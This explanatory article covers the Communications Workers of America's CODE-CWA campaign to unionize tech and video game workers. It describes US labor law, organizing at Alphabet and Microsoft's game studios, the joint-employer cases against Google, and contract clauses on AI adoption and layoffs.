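# CODE-CWA: the Communications Workers of America's campaign to organize tech workers

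## What CODE-CWA is and the labor law it works with

The Campaign to Organize Digital Employees (CODE-CWA) is a project of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union with hundreds of thousands of members in telecommunications, media, airlines and other industries. CWA funds and runs the campaign, which it launched in January 2020 to help people in technology, video games and other digital businesses in the United States and Canada form unions. CODE-CWA describes itself on its website as a union movement of thousands of workers, but the people who organize through it become members of CWA itself, usually in one of its chartered branches, called locals. CWA's *Video Game Workers Launch Industry-Wide Union* (2025) reports that the campaign had helped more than 6,500 tech and game workers organize by March 2025.

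Workers can reach an organizer through a web form or by phone. CWA promises confidentiality and asks for a personal email address, not a work one. Training comes early, in three recurring public classes taught jointly by staff and union members. CODE-CWA's *Organizer Training* lists them as an introduction to unions, a class on organizing coworkers, and a class on building an organizing committee, the group of workers who lead a union drive from inside. Judging by its handout, CODE-CWA's *Organizer Training* (2022), much of the first class is about conversation. Workers map the teams and social groups at their workplace, identify the people others follow, and practice talking to coworkers one at a time. The conversation has five steps: introducing oneself, drawing out the coworker's story, describing what a union could do, gauging support and asking for some action, and preparing the coworker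 for the objections management will raise, which organizers call inoculation. Workers rehearse the conversation in pairs, with eight minutes per turn.

CWA staff stay with a group after the classes, through the public campaign and into bargaining, but the workers' long-term membership is in a CWA local. Workers at the Internet Archive, the San Francisco digital library, are seeking to join Local 9415 in Oakland, and the staff of BattleAxe Digital, a Washington agency with progressive clients, joined Local 2336. A local can take in members from many employers, and one employer's staff can belong to several locals. Employees of EveryAction, which makes software for nonprofits, planned to bargain as a single group while belonging to three locals in different cities. Locals also train workers. 48 Hills (2021) reported that Local 1400 trained members of the new Alphabet Workers Union at Google's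 parent company, partly because so few people in tech had any experience of organizing.

### Origins

CWA grew out of the telephone industry. According to its own history (CWA, 2024), AT&T set up company-run associations that displaced nearly all the early telephone locals of an older electrical workers' union. In 1935 Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), which banned such company unions and protected workers who organized. Telephone workers then built the independent unions from which CWA descends.

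CWA's first notable attempt to organize software workers came in the late 1990s, when it helped contractors at Microsoft form the Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, or WashTech. CWA describes WashTech's efforts for Microsoft's contract workers as pioneering, but KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that WashTech and a similar group at IBM fell far short of the support they needed for government recognition, and that most such groups have long since folded. Some of the people stayed, including a CWA organizer who told the Tech Workers Coalition (2022), a network of activists in the industry, about starting as a WashTech volunteer before moving to office work and then an organizing job. The organizer remembered learning to organize in a living room with a pencil and a legal pad, and hearing complaints about employer-sponsored visas and pay secrecy that tech workers still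 make.

The second source was video games. Activists founded Game Workers Unite, an international grassroots network, after the 2018 Game Developers Conference. A delegation from the network attended CWA's convention in August 2019, and that December its Toronto chapter signed a partnership agreement with CWA Canada. That month CWA also filed charges with the government on behalf of five workers whom Google had fired. So CWA already had contacts in both industries when it announced CODE-CWA in January 2020. It hired two organizers to lead the campaign: Emma Kinema, a co-founder of Game Workers Unite, on the West Coast, and Wes McEnany, from the Fight for 15 campaign for low-wage workers, on the East Coast. CODE-CWA dates its first gathering to early 2020, when it flew in dozens of worker-organizers to train and share their experiences.

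Kinema was still with the campaign in March 2025, when NABET-CWA's *CWA Members Organize the Video Game Industry at GDC 2025* (2025) listed her as Senior Campaign Lead. Tom Smith, CWA's Senior Director of Organizing, oversaw organizing across the whole union.

### Unions that CODE-CWA is not

Several other unions organize tech workers, and some have confusingly similar names. The NewsGuild-CWA, which represents journalists and other news staff, is the most closely related to CODE-CWA. CWA's *Local Officer Resource Manual* (2023) gives it its own section in the chapter on CWA's organization, alongside the flight attendants and the broadcast technicians. The distinction between the NewsGuild and CODE-CWA is sometimes unclear. The engineers and other technical staff of the New York Times organized with the NewsGuild, but NYU Libraries' *Series XIII*, a catalogue of archived union websites, lists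 them in its entry on CODE-CWA.

The union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, an early success in the tech industry, is part of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU) and has no tie to CWA. The British Communication Workers Union (CWU) is organizing workers at Google DeepMind in London, also without CWA's involvement. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* reported that staff at Meta teamed up in 2026 with the CWU's tech branch, United Tech and Allied Workers.

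Union recognition depends on national law. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has staff in many countries who campaign together under one name, but only the US staff voted to join CWA in September 2026. Their British colleagues were still petitioning for recognition.

### From a first meeting to a contract

The NLRA governs nearly everything CODE-CWA does in the United States. An invented company, Fernway, which makes route-planning software, can illustrate how the law works. Fernway has 100 engineers, testers and support agents on its payroll, and 12 managers over them. Another 15 testers come through a staffing agency, and a few freelance illustrators draw the maps.

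The organizing committee first has to decide which jobs the union would represent, a group called the bargaining unit. At Fernway, it would probably be the 100 employees who aren't managers. The committee then asks coworkers to sign cards authorizing the union to represent them. Signatures from 30 percent of the unit, or 30 people, would be enough to request an election from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act. Organizers normally wait for far more, since support tends to shrink once management starts arguing against the union. Suppose 65 people sign.

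With 65 cards, the union can ask Fernway for voluntary recognition, which means accepting a duty to bargain with the union. An employer may grant this on proof of majority support, without a vote. BattleAxe Digital did so within 24 hours of receiving its workers' letter, CWA announced in September 2026. If Fernway refuses, the NLRB holds a secret-ballot election, decided by a majority of the votes cast. If 90 people vote, the union needs 46 votes. The Wikimedia Foundation's US staff asked for recognition in July 2026 with cards from what CWA called a supermajority, were refused, and won an election by early September. Workers can also request recognition and petition for an election at the same time. CWA's *Internet Archive Workers Launch Union Campaign with Communications Workers of America* describes a letter to management and an election petition on the same November day, with a promise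 to withdraw the petition if management agreed.

After workers sign cards and before they vote, Fernway may campaign against the union, but it may not threaten, punish or bribe anyone over it. CODE-CWA's *Know Your Rights* also lists asking workers their opinion of the union as prohibited. That is somewhat too simple, because the usual legal test is whether the questioning is coercive. To avoid a hostile campaign, CWA uses neutrality agreements, in which an employer makes a binding promise not to oppose its workers' choice about joining a union. Many of these agreements also commit the employer to accept signed cards in place of an election. In 2022, Microsoft signed a neutrality agreement with CWA that covered its planned purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard.

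Once the union is recognized, the act requires the employer to bargain with it, according to a PLI legal handbook. The union represents all 100 people in the unit, including those who voted no. Workers who don't join CWA still get fair representation but cannot vote for the union's officers. CWA's *Security Agreements and Agency Fee Objections* explains that they may owe a fee for the cost of representation, though about half of the states forbid such fees. Fernway must bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other working conditions, but it does not have to agree to anything. The law sets no deadline for a first contract, so a recognized union can go a long time without one. Members can strike to pressure Fernway. CODE-CWA tells workers that 98 percent of first contracts are reached without a strike, and that CWA members strike during contract negotiations only after a majority vote.

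The result is a contract, also called a collective bargaining agreement, which binds both sides. Suppose Fernway's contract promises 60 days' notice of any layoff, and a year later the company dismisses four testers with a week's notice. Their union files a grievance, a formal complaint that the company has broken the contract. Union and management meet to try to settle it, usually at more than one level. If they fail, an outside arbitrator hears the case and can order Fernway to pay the testers for the missing weeks. CWA (2026) relies on this process when it tells members that their contracts move faster than legislation on AI. It describes a contract as a set of rules that workers can "grieve, arbitrate, and enforce."

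### When the union lacks a majority

Suppose only 25 people at Fernway support the union. They can still form a union, elect officers and pay dues. They can also petition, speak to reporters and file charges with the NLRB. But Fernway doesn't have to meet or bargain with them, and they have no contract for an arbitrator to enforce.

This is called a non-contract union, a minority union or, more optimistically, a pre-majority union. The Labor Notes (2026) conference, a gathering of union activists, described the form as available to any group of workers now, including those who think an election is years away and those who do not want a contract. WashTech was in effect such a union, and its fate shows the form's weakness. No employer is obliged to deal with a non-contract union, so it depends entirely on its members staying active.

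In return, a non-contract union has more freedom over who can join. A bargaining unit has to fit the legal relationship between particular workers and a particular employer. The 15 agency testers at Fernway are contract workers, the industry's term for people who work for a tech company through a temporary agency, vendor or contractor. The agency is their employer on paper, so bringing them into the same unit as Fernway's own staff raises a legal question about who controls their jobs. A non-contract union can sign them up without settling that question. In an advertisement for a CODE-CWA *Lead Organizer* near Seattle, the campaign described a still-secret union of this type, open to a tech company's direct employees and to its "Temps Vendors and Contractors." United Videogame Workers-CWA, which started in March 2025 and is a CWA local in its own right, extends the idea to a whole industry.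 GDC's *Fight and Ye Shall Receive* (2026) describes it as open to any game worker in North America.

### Protected concerted activity

The act protects workers who join together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. This is called protected concerted activity, and the law forbids an employer to retaliate for it. CWA's examples include discussing working conditions with a coworker, circulating a petition, refusing together to do unsafe work, and going as a group to management or a government agency. Two people are enough, and one person can qualify when acting on others' authority, carrying a group's complaint to the employer, or trying to get a group together. If a Fernway support agent emails the team to propose a joint complaint about night shifts, the act protects the email even if nobody replies.

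According to CWA's summary, workers can lose protection if their conduct is egregiously offensive, if they maliciously make statements they know to be false, or if they publicly disparage the employer's product without connecting the complaint to a labor dispute. The last exception is a risk for workers who object mainly to what the company sells.

A worker who suffers retaliation has six months to file an unfair labor practice charge with an NLRB regional office. The agency's staff investigate the charge, and its attorneys prosecute if they find merit. For that reason, *Labor Unions & Labor Law*, the Washington Lawyers' Committee's manual for legal clinics, recommends the procedure to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

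The act excludes large groups of workers. It does not cover independent contractors such as Fernway's illustrators, though it does protect the agency testers, who count as employees. Nor does it cover supervisors, roughly those who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. How many senior staff this excludes has long been disputed. In *NLRB Ruling Threatens Millions with Loss of Union Voice*, CWA protested that an earlier ruling on nurses gave employers a road map for relabeling ordinary workers as supervisors, and a tech company could do the same with its many "leads". The act also excludes government employees, who depend on other laws. The 8,400 information technology workers at the University of California, whom CWA (2026) calls the largest tech union in the country, therefore bargain under California law. They belong to UPTE-CWA, another CWA affiliate.

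People without the act's protection can still organize, but at greater risk. CODE-CWA's favorite example is the writers for Voltage, a maker of mobile romance games. They went on strike even though they were independent contractors whom the company could have dropped at once. By the campaign's account, they won raises averaging 78 percent.

### "Values are working conditions"

Most of CWA's case for unions applies as much to programmers as to phone technicians, but CODE-CWA adds the premise, printed in capitals on its website, that values are working conditions. It reasons that people in these industries take their jobs partly out of conviction, and that their products affect enormous numbers of people. What the employer does with their labor is therefore as much a part of the job as the hours are, and a union is the natural way to have a say in it. CWA's launch announcement already included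 both kinds of complaint, listing secrecy around contracts with the Department of Defense and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) alongside unequal pay and long stretches of forced overtime.

Considerable evidence supports this account of why tech workers organize. In 2018 thousands of Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment claims, while staff at Salesforce and Microsoft signed letters against sales to the border agency and the military. Jerry Davis, a professor of management at the University of Michigan, told Communications of the ACM (2021) that efforts like the Alphabet Workers Union arose from a company's failure to live up to its professed values, and that such issues can matter to employees whatever their pay. Davis was less sure that the unions would have much leverage once remote work let companies hire anywhere. Similar concerns have continued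 to motivate organizing. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) profiled a Google product manager who began organizing over the use of the company's technology in Gaza, though through the Tech Workers Coalition and not through CWA.

As a statement of law, the premise is much more ambitious. Roughly, an employer must bargain over "working conditions" and may not punish workers for protesting together about them. A company's choice of customers has traditionally counted as a business decision outside that category. If values were working conditions, the duty to bargain and the ban on retaliation would both cover what the company builds and for whom. CODE-CWA words its claim carefully, writing that "we believe" the right to act together extends to "the ethical use of our labor." The statute does not mention the subject. An employer may put a promise about product ethics into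 a contract, and a union with enough support can press for one, but under the traditional reading Fernway could refuse even to discuss its customer list and still be bargaining in good faith.

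## How the campaign gains recognition, and whom it has organized

CODE-CWA usually organizes one employer at a time, through voluntary recognition or an NLRB election. This approach has worked best at companies with at most a few hundred workers. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, CWA has relied on a non-contract union instead. The campaign has organized the most people at Microsoft's game studios, where CWA had a neutrality agreement.

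### One employer at a time

The campaign's first success came in March 2020, when Glitch, whose software let people build small web applications together, voluntarily recognized a union of its staff. A year later the workers ratified a contract. CODE-CWA's *Campaigns Mockup*, a list of unions that runs to July 2023, describes it as the first collective bargaining agreement in the US tech industry. The unit has since dissolved. Fastly bought Glitch in 2022 and later shut down its main service. In December 2021, workers at Vodeo Games, a small studio, gained the first recognized game union in North America. The studio closed the following year.

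Voluntary recognition can be quick. At Heart Machine, a Los Angeles game studio, organizers waited for a supermajority of eligible coworkers to declare their support before asking management for recognition in February 2026. CWA (2026) announced the studio's agreement shortly before the Game Developers Conference that March. The unit is "wall-to-wall", meaning it covers all frontline employees, not just one department. People outside the unit sometimes help persuade the employer. When staff at Paizo, which publishes the tabletop game Pathfinder, asked for a union in 2021, the company's freelancers took collective action in support.

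Many of the companies on CODE-CWA's list serve progressive causes, including Blue State, Mobilize, Catalist, EveryAction and ActBlue Technical Services. These companies are probably easier to organize because their customers would dislike a public fight with a union. Nearly 250 workers at EveryAction unionized in September 2021, forming what the campaign says was then the largest recognized tech unit in the country. The petition website Change.org recognized its workers' union in the United States and Canada.

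Other employers have insisted on an election. More than 600 tech workers at the New York Times organized with the NewsGuild and petitioned for one in July 2021. They held a one-day strike over what they considered unfair labor practices, and won the vote in March 2022 by 404 to 88. At AppFolio, a property software company, the people behind an AI assistant named Lisa petitioned in March 2022 and won their vote that June.

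The campaign does not list its defeats. At Medium, the blogging platform, a drive for voluntary recognition in early 2021 ended one person short of a majority. Mapbox, which makes mapping software, declined to recognize a union that summer, although organizers said most of the eligible staff had signed cards. The workers then voted against the union, 123 to 81.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

Alphabet had about 135,000 employees in early 2021. If all of them had been eligible for a single bargaining unit, a petition for an election would have needed about 40,000 signatures. In January 2021, about 200 workers instead announced a non-contract union, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA). They opened it to contract workers as well as employees of Google and its sister companies. AWU-CWA started as part of CWA Local 1400 and now has its own local, 9009.

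CODE-CWA reports that AWU-CWA's membership passed 900 within the first month. It was still around 900 in April, or 0.7 percent of Alphabet's employees. The union later reported more than 1,000 members, but Alphabet has grown to more than 180,000 employees, so AWU-CWA would need over 1,800 members to reach 1 percent. Some members are contract workers, who aren't included in Alphabet's headcount, so the union's share of the company's own employees is smaller than these figures suggest.

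Supporters of the model can cite gains the union made without a majority. By CODE-CWA's account, the union got a data center worker her job back, secured extra pay for interns, and won a vendor's employee the right to have a chosen name on company badges. The union also reaches people outside its membership. In July 2026, members circulated a petition for stronger job security. *Google workers are demanding job security protections* (Graham, 2026) reported more than 4,000 signatures, and TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) gave a slightly higher count.

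But signing a petition is much easier than paying dues, and Google can ignore it. More than five years after its founding, AWU-CWA still had to petition for protections that a recognized union could demand in bargaining. Its early victories mostly concerned individuals or small groups, where the company could give way without conceding much. The union's best argument for the model may be that it gives organizers a permanent base inside Alphabet from which to look for smaller groups that could win an election. So far they have found those groups among contract workers.

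### Contract workers and the joint-employer question

AWU-CWA won its first election in March 2022, when a staffing contractor's employees at a Google Fiber store in Kansas City voted 9 to 1 for the union. In such a unit, the contractor has to bargain as the direct employer, but it may have little to offer if Google decides the hours, the benefits or how people do the work. AWU-CWA has therefore argued in two later cases that Google is a joint employer, a company with enough control over another firm's workers that it must bargain alongside that firm.

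The outcome of the two cases depended on a rule that the NLRB adopted in 2020. Under the rule, companies are joint employers if they share or jointly decide essential terms of employment: wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharse, discipline, supervision and direction. The company must have "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one of them. Google lost under this standard, although Bloomberg Tax's *Google to Fight NLRB Over Joint Employer Finding in D.C. Circuit* notes that an all-Republican board wrote it and that it is friendlier to employers than the alternatives.

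#### YouTube Music

The first case concerned a team in Austin, Texas, that looked after the quality of YouTube Music's data. The team worked for Cognizant, a consulting company, under a contract that Google had repeatedly extended since 2019. AWU-CWA petitioned for an election in October 2022 and named both companies. An NLRB regional director found that the companies were joint employers, and the workers voted 41 to 0 for the union in April 2023, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The NLRB's board in Washington upheld the result that July, agreeing that Google directly controlled the team's supervision, benefits and hours.

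Google and Cognizant then refused to bargain, which is the normal way to get such a dispute into court. An employer cannot directly appeal the NLRB's certification of a union, but it can appeal the board's finding that its refusal to bargain is illegal. The board ruled against both companies in January 2024. Their contract expired the following month, and the Austin project ended with it. Cognizant now does some of the work overseas under a different contract.

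In April 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the companies' appeal without deciding whether Google had been a joint employer. Henderson (2025) wrote for the court in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers of America v. National Labor Relations Board* that the case was moot because Google and Cognizant no longer had the relationship on which the bargaining order depended. The court also vacated the order, which voided the NLRB's finding. Henderson called the timing "troubling" because the regional director had ruled against Google around the time of year the companies usually renewed their contract. But the contract had expired on its own terms, and both companies had asked the court to decide the case, so she found no attempt at manipulation.

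The unanimous vote therefore led to no bargaining. Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* concluded that companies can use both legal and business tactics to escape their duties to contract workers. AWU-CWA had also filed eight other charges, including one over allegedly retaliatory firings. Henderson left the NLRB free to revive its joint-employer finding if it upholds any of those charges.

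#### Google Help

The second group writes, edits and designs content for Google's help pages, working remotely for Accenture Flex, a subsidiary of the consulting company Accenture. They voted 26 to 2 for AWU-CWA in ballots counted in November 2023. A year later the NLRB rejected Google's challenge 2 to 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024).

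Unlike Cognizant, Accenture bargained with the workers, who had a contract by December 2024, the first for any group that AWU-CWA represents. CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable* describes it as a contract "with a Google office", which overstates Google's role, because Google had refused to take part. The workers have since been negotiating a second contract with Accenture.

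On April 8, 2026, the NLRB found Google's refusal illegal and ordered it to bargain. In *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC*, Murphy, Prouty and Mayer (2026) held that Google had already argued that it was not a joint employer and lost, and could not argue this again without new evidence. They therefore did not re-examine the question. Google argued that it had stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture's staff in July 2024, and that a main reason for the original finding therefore no longer applied. The board replied that Google should have raised this before the November 2024 ruling.

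That change is a problem for the union even if it wins the case. Under the 2020 rule, a company can avoid becoming a joint employer by giving up control, and Henderson said that Google and Cognizant could write future contracts with this in mind. If Google gives up control by dropping minimum standards for its vendors, the contract workers may lose protections they had before they organized.

The penalty for refusing to bargain is also light. Google must bargain on request and post a notice for 60 days, but it owes the workers nothing for the delay. A 1970 NLRB precedent prevents the board from awarding them what a contract might have brought. Prouty wanted to overturn that precedent, but his two colleagues declined. The order came 28 months after the union's certification, so an employer in Google's position has good reason to keep litigating.

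Google told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that it did not object to the Accenture employees forming a union, but that it did not control their terms of employment and should have no part in the bargaining. Google appealed the NLRB's joint-employer ruling in Washington, and AWU-CWA appealed in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026) sent both petitions to the Ninth Circuit by random draw. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) called this a blow to Google, because that court has largely sided with the NLRB. A ruling on the merits would settle the question that the YouTube Music case left open.

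### Neutrality at Microsoft

In January 2022, Microsoft announced that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty* and *World of Warcraft*, for nearly $69 billion. The purchase needed approval from competition regulators, and the US Federal Trade Commission had begun to consider how mergers affect workers. CWA, which was already organizing at Activision Blizzard, had raised concerns about the deal. In June 2022, Microsoft signed its neutrality agreement with CWA, and the union then urged regulators to approve the purchase.

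The sale closed in October 2023, and the agreement was to take effect at Activision Blizzard 60 days later. Workers could talk freely with each other and the union, and register their choice privately through a streamlined process instead of a contested election. If Microsoft and CWA could not settle a disagreement over the terms, an arbitrator would decide it quickly.

Organizing at Activision had been much harder before. Quality assurance (QA) testers at its Raven Software studio, who look for faults in games before release, went on strike in December 2021 and announced their union the next month. Their unit of only about 30 people won an election in May 2022, after what CODE-CWA describes as several months of union busting by Activision Blizzard. Testers at Blizzard's studio in Albany, New York, petitioned for a union election that July.

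Microsoft took a similar approach at ZeniMax, a game company it already owned, and more than 300 testers there gained a union in January 2023. Nearly 600 Activision testers followed in March 2024. *Activision QA Workers On Call of Duty Finalize Union Contract* (Carpenter, 2026) describes them as the first group to organize under the agreement itself. The *World of Warcraft* team formed Activision Blizzard's first wall-to-wall union in July 2024, and the *Overwatch*, *Diablo* and *Hearthstone* teams also organized. By March 2026, nearly 4,000 workers had organized at Microsoft's studios, according to CWA.

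Neutrality probably explains much of this growth. CODE-CWA has not grown comparably at any large tech company that opposed a union or stayed uninvolved. Still, the workers had their own reasons to organize, including repeated layoffs, and the Raven testers had already shown that a union at Activision was possible. The agreement expired in 2025 and, as Carpenter points out, included no commitments about bargaining.

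### From recognition to a first contract

Microsoft's neutrality helped workers gain recognition, but they still waited more than two years for contracts.

| Unit | Size | Recognition or vote | First contract | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch | Under 100 | March 2020 | March 2021 | 12 months |
| Raven testers | About 30 | May 2022 | 2025 | About 3 years |
| ZeniMax testers | Over 300 | January 2023 | June 2025 | 29 months |
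| Google Help staff at Accenture | 28 voters | November 2023 | December 2024 | 13 months |
| Activision testers | Nearly 600, later over 260 | March 2024 | December 2026 | 33 months |
| Blizzard teams | Nearly 1,900 | July 2024 (*World of Warcraft*) | September 2026 | 26 months (*World of Warcraft*) |

The two fastest contracts covered small groups, which had fewer jobs and offices to negotiate over. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Raven unit was just as small and waited about three years. Workers in Santa Fe at Meow Wolf, an arts company that builds immersive exhibitions, won their election in late 2020 and had a contract by the summer of 2022, according to CODE-CWA. They reached a contract faster than any Microsoft unit in the table.

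Blizzard's workers negotiated together for two years and ratified a contract in September 2026. CWA announced that the contract covers testers, artists and engineers across the company's game teams and shared services. Slashdot's *Union Contract with Microsoft Ratified by 1,900 Blizzard Developers and Workers* (2026), quoting the games site Kotaku, adds that the deal merged many small unions into three larger bargaining units.

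The Activision testers needed more pressure to get a deal. When talks stalled, they voted overwhelmingly to authorize a strike, CWA reports, and they reached an agreement within weeks of the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4*. Jenna Huffman, a tester on the bargaining committee, told Carpenter that the release and the threat of a strike around it had been the union's greatest leverage. Even so, Activision would not agree to protect the testers from orders to return to the office.

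By the time the unit ratified its contract, it had shrunk from nearly 600 people to a little over 260. A CWA representative attributed the loss to layoffs at Activision Blizzard and Microsoft. A union that is still negotiating has no contract terms on layoffs to enforce. After the 33-month wait, fewer than half of the people who formed the union in 2024 can have been there to benefit from its contract.

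### United Videogame Workers

United Videogame Workers, the industry-wide local launched in March 2025, admits workers directly, whatever their employer or job status. That includes people who have just lost their jobs or who freelance for several studios, for whom a union tied to one employer is of little use. CWA describes the local as a training ground where members learn the skills and make the contacts to organize their own studios.

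So far the union has acted more like an advocacy group than a bargaining agent. CWA (2026) reports that on its first anniversary the union marched at the Game Developers Conference, began consulting workers on a proposed Game Workers' Bill of Rights, and announced an online conference for that May. It also launched a petition asking studios to refuse entry to immigration agents who lack a judicial warrant. CWA gave no membership figure in the announcement.

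Like AWU-CWA, it cannot make an employer bargain, so its value to the campaign will depend on whether members win recognition at their own workplaces. It does at least let CWA keep in touch with activists who move between studios or lose their jobs, as many game workers do.

### How many workers the campaign has organized

CWA's count of more than 6,500 workers dates from March 2025. In May 2025 it gave the total as over 6,000, which probably reflects looser rounding rather than a decline. Microsoft's game workers, who numbered nearly 4,000 by March 2026, probably make up more than half of any current total.

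These figures count people whom CWA says it has helped organize, not members or people with a contract. A running total like this does not fall when a company closes or lays off half a unit. If the ZeniMax unit is still as large as it was in 2023, the contracts at Blizzard, Activision and ZeniMax cover roughly 2,500 people. That means well over a thousand of the 4,000 at Microsoft work under smaller contracts, are still waiting for one, or have left. The total also excludes some of the tech workers CWA represents, since the University of California's technology workers alone would exceed it.

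## Bargaining over AI, automation and layoffs

CWA responds to AI at work mainly through union contracts. Its agreements with Microsoft's game studios give workers notice of new tools and a chance to bargain over how those tools affect their jobs, but the union cannot veto the technology. The agreements also make layoffs slower and more expensive.

### What CWA asks for

In 2023, CWA's executive board set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence with members from call centers, telecommunications, journalism and tech. Some belonged to AWU-CWA and worked on AI systems at Google and other Alphabet companies. CWA presented the committee's conclusions that December in *Communications Workers of America Announces Union Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The committee recommended that bargaining teams raise AI early, demand information from employers, and check whether new tools could bypass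 existing contract protections. It said workers should have a say at every stage of a tool's development and use. It also wanted contract language against invasive surveillance, unfair automated decisions, faster and more stressful work, lower pay and the loss of union members' work.

CWA's later, undated list, *People-Powered Principles for AI*, keeps most of these demands and adds human oversight of AI decisions, protection for workers' data and digital likenesses, and a right for workers to refuse work on AI systems they consider unethical. It also calls for workers to share in the gains when AI raises productivity. On job losses, the 2023 principles called for protection against the reduction of union members' work, while the later list emphasizes a plan to help displaced workers through the transition. CWA seems to expect that it cannot prevent all of the losses.

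Both documents state that the union's goal in bargaining is to spread the benefits of new technologies, "not to stop" them. The goal is partly a matter of principle, but it also fits the law, which gives a union much more say over a new technology's effects than over its adoption.

### Decisions and effects

US labor law distinguishes between bargaining over a business decision and bargaining over its effects on workers. In the leading case, *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its employees who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract but did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to matter. When a decision eliminates jobs but mainly concerns the direction of the business, an employer must bargain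 over the decision itself only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business.

Some decisions pass that test. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Court held that the manufacturer had to bargain over the replacement itself, largely because it was trying to cut labor costs, which bargaining could address.

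An AI tool could fall under either precedent. If a company buys software to do its testers' existing work more cheaply, the union can argue that the case resembles *Fibreboard*. If the company redesigns its whole way of making games, management can argue that this is a decision about the business. The union has a stronger case over tools that monitor workers, since the NLRB held in 1997 that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace.

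Even when an employer must bargain over a decision, it can usually go ahead once talks reach a genuine deadlock. A union can also give up its right to bargain over particular decisions by agreeing to a contract that reserves them for management.

### The ZeniMax contract

The ZeniMax testers reached a tentative agreement on AI in December 2023, a week after CWA published its principles. CODE-CWA described it as the first AI agreement for a union at a major US tech company. The text became Article 15 of the *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025), the contract the testers ratified in June 2025.

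Most of Article 15 consists of principles Microsoft had already announced for itself. AI systems must be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. The stated goal is for technology to "benefit rather than harm workers." In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, CWA president Claude Cummings Jr. said Microsoft was "bound to follow through" because the principles were now part of an enforceable contract. The report noted that the language sets no detailed parameters. An arbitrator would have trouble deciding, for example, whether a bug-finding tool "empowers everyone."

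The article's last sentence requires ZeniMax to notify the union when AI or any other automation "may impact" the testers' work and, on request, to bargain over the impacts. The low threshold favors the union, which does not have to show that the effect will be large or even certain.

Article 2, on management rights, is less favorable to the testers. It lets ZeniMax choose its methods and processes and abolish positions without bargaining over those decisions, unless another article requires it to. Article 15 provides only for bargaining over impacts. A union with no contract could at least try the *Fibreboard* argument, but the ZeniMax testers appear to have given it up in their contract. In return, Article 2 requires ZeniMax to give 14 days' notice of changes that affect their jobs or working conditions, except in emergencies, and to bargain over the effects before the changes take place.

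### The 2026 contracts

Blizzard's testers in Albany and Austin ratified a three-year contract in January 2026. CWA's *Blizzard Quality Assurance Workers Ratify Video Game Union Contract With Microsoft* (2026) says it contains "enhanced regulations" that ensure AI "supports, not replaces or harms, workers." Taken literally, that would be a much stronger promise than ZeniMax's, but the union's summary does not quote the clause or explain how it would prevent replacement. In September, the terms of the larger Blizzard deal were extended to these testers.

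Slashdot, quoting Kotaku, reports that the September deal accepts AI as potentially useful "to support human judgment and creativity" and keeps AI-assisted work under "appropriate human control and review for accuracy and quality." Before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect union members' work, Blizzard must bargain over the impacts. CWA announced that Blizzard must bargain over the "usage" of AI, which sounds like a say in the decision to use it, but Kotaku and Jacobin's *Video Game Workers at Blizzard Won First Union Contracts* (2026) refer to bargaining over its impact.

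The Blizzard clause improves on ZeniMax's with its human review provision, which gives the union a specific standard to enforce. It is weaker in that it requires bargaining only over material effects, so Blizzard could argue that a small trial does not count. Its requirement to bargain before a change is introduced is only a limited advance, because ZeniMax's Article 2 already requires this for most changes.

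Even so, the clause was probably not easy to win. Alison Veneto, a senior editor at Blizzard, says in *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract* (Grayson, 2026) that the company resisted putting in writing even benefits it had provided for 20 years. The two sides spent two days bargaining over the free game keys and in-game money that employees receive. The contracts last four to five years, depending on the bargaining group, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Blizzard developers ratify first union contract with Microsoft*. That gives workers stability, but a clause written in 2026 will still have to cover AI tools in use in 2030.

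The Activision testers' contract followed in December 2026. CWA says it includes "guardrails on unilateral AI implementations", recall rights after layoffs, and limits on mandatory overtime. The word "unilateral" suggests that this contract, too, requires the company to notify the union and bargain, but CWA's announcement does not give the terms.

### A different approach for Google's contract writers

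The contract for the Accenture writers and designers who produce Google's help pages never mentions AI, yet in some ways it protects their work more directly. Accenture Flex and Alphabet Workers Union-CWA's *Collective Bargaining Agreement*, which took effect in January 2025, requires Accenture to assign the kind of work the unit does to its members, whether they use existing technology or "new or modified processes or technology." If Accenture introduced a system that drafted help pages, the union could insist that its members operate the system and edit the drafts.

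The clause does not guarantee that the work will still need as many people. It also does not bind Google, which has refused to bargain and could generate the pages itself or stop buying them from Accenture. The contract also bans keystroke and mouse monitoring, which is one of the few specific bans on surveillance that CWA has won. A committee of two workers and two managers discusses the tools the writers use, but Accenture only has to make a good-faith effort to respond to feedback.

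### Layoff protections

Grayson reports that Microsoft laid off 1,600 employees earlier in 2026 and planned to cut another 1,600. The layoff terms may therefore matter more to many game workers than the AI clauses, since the layoff terms apply whether or not the company admits that AI was the reason for the cuts.

| Term | ZeniMax testers | Blizzard teams | Google Help staff at Accenture |
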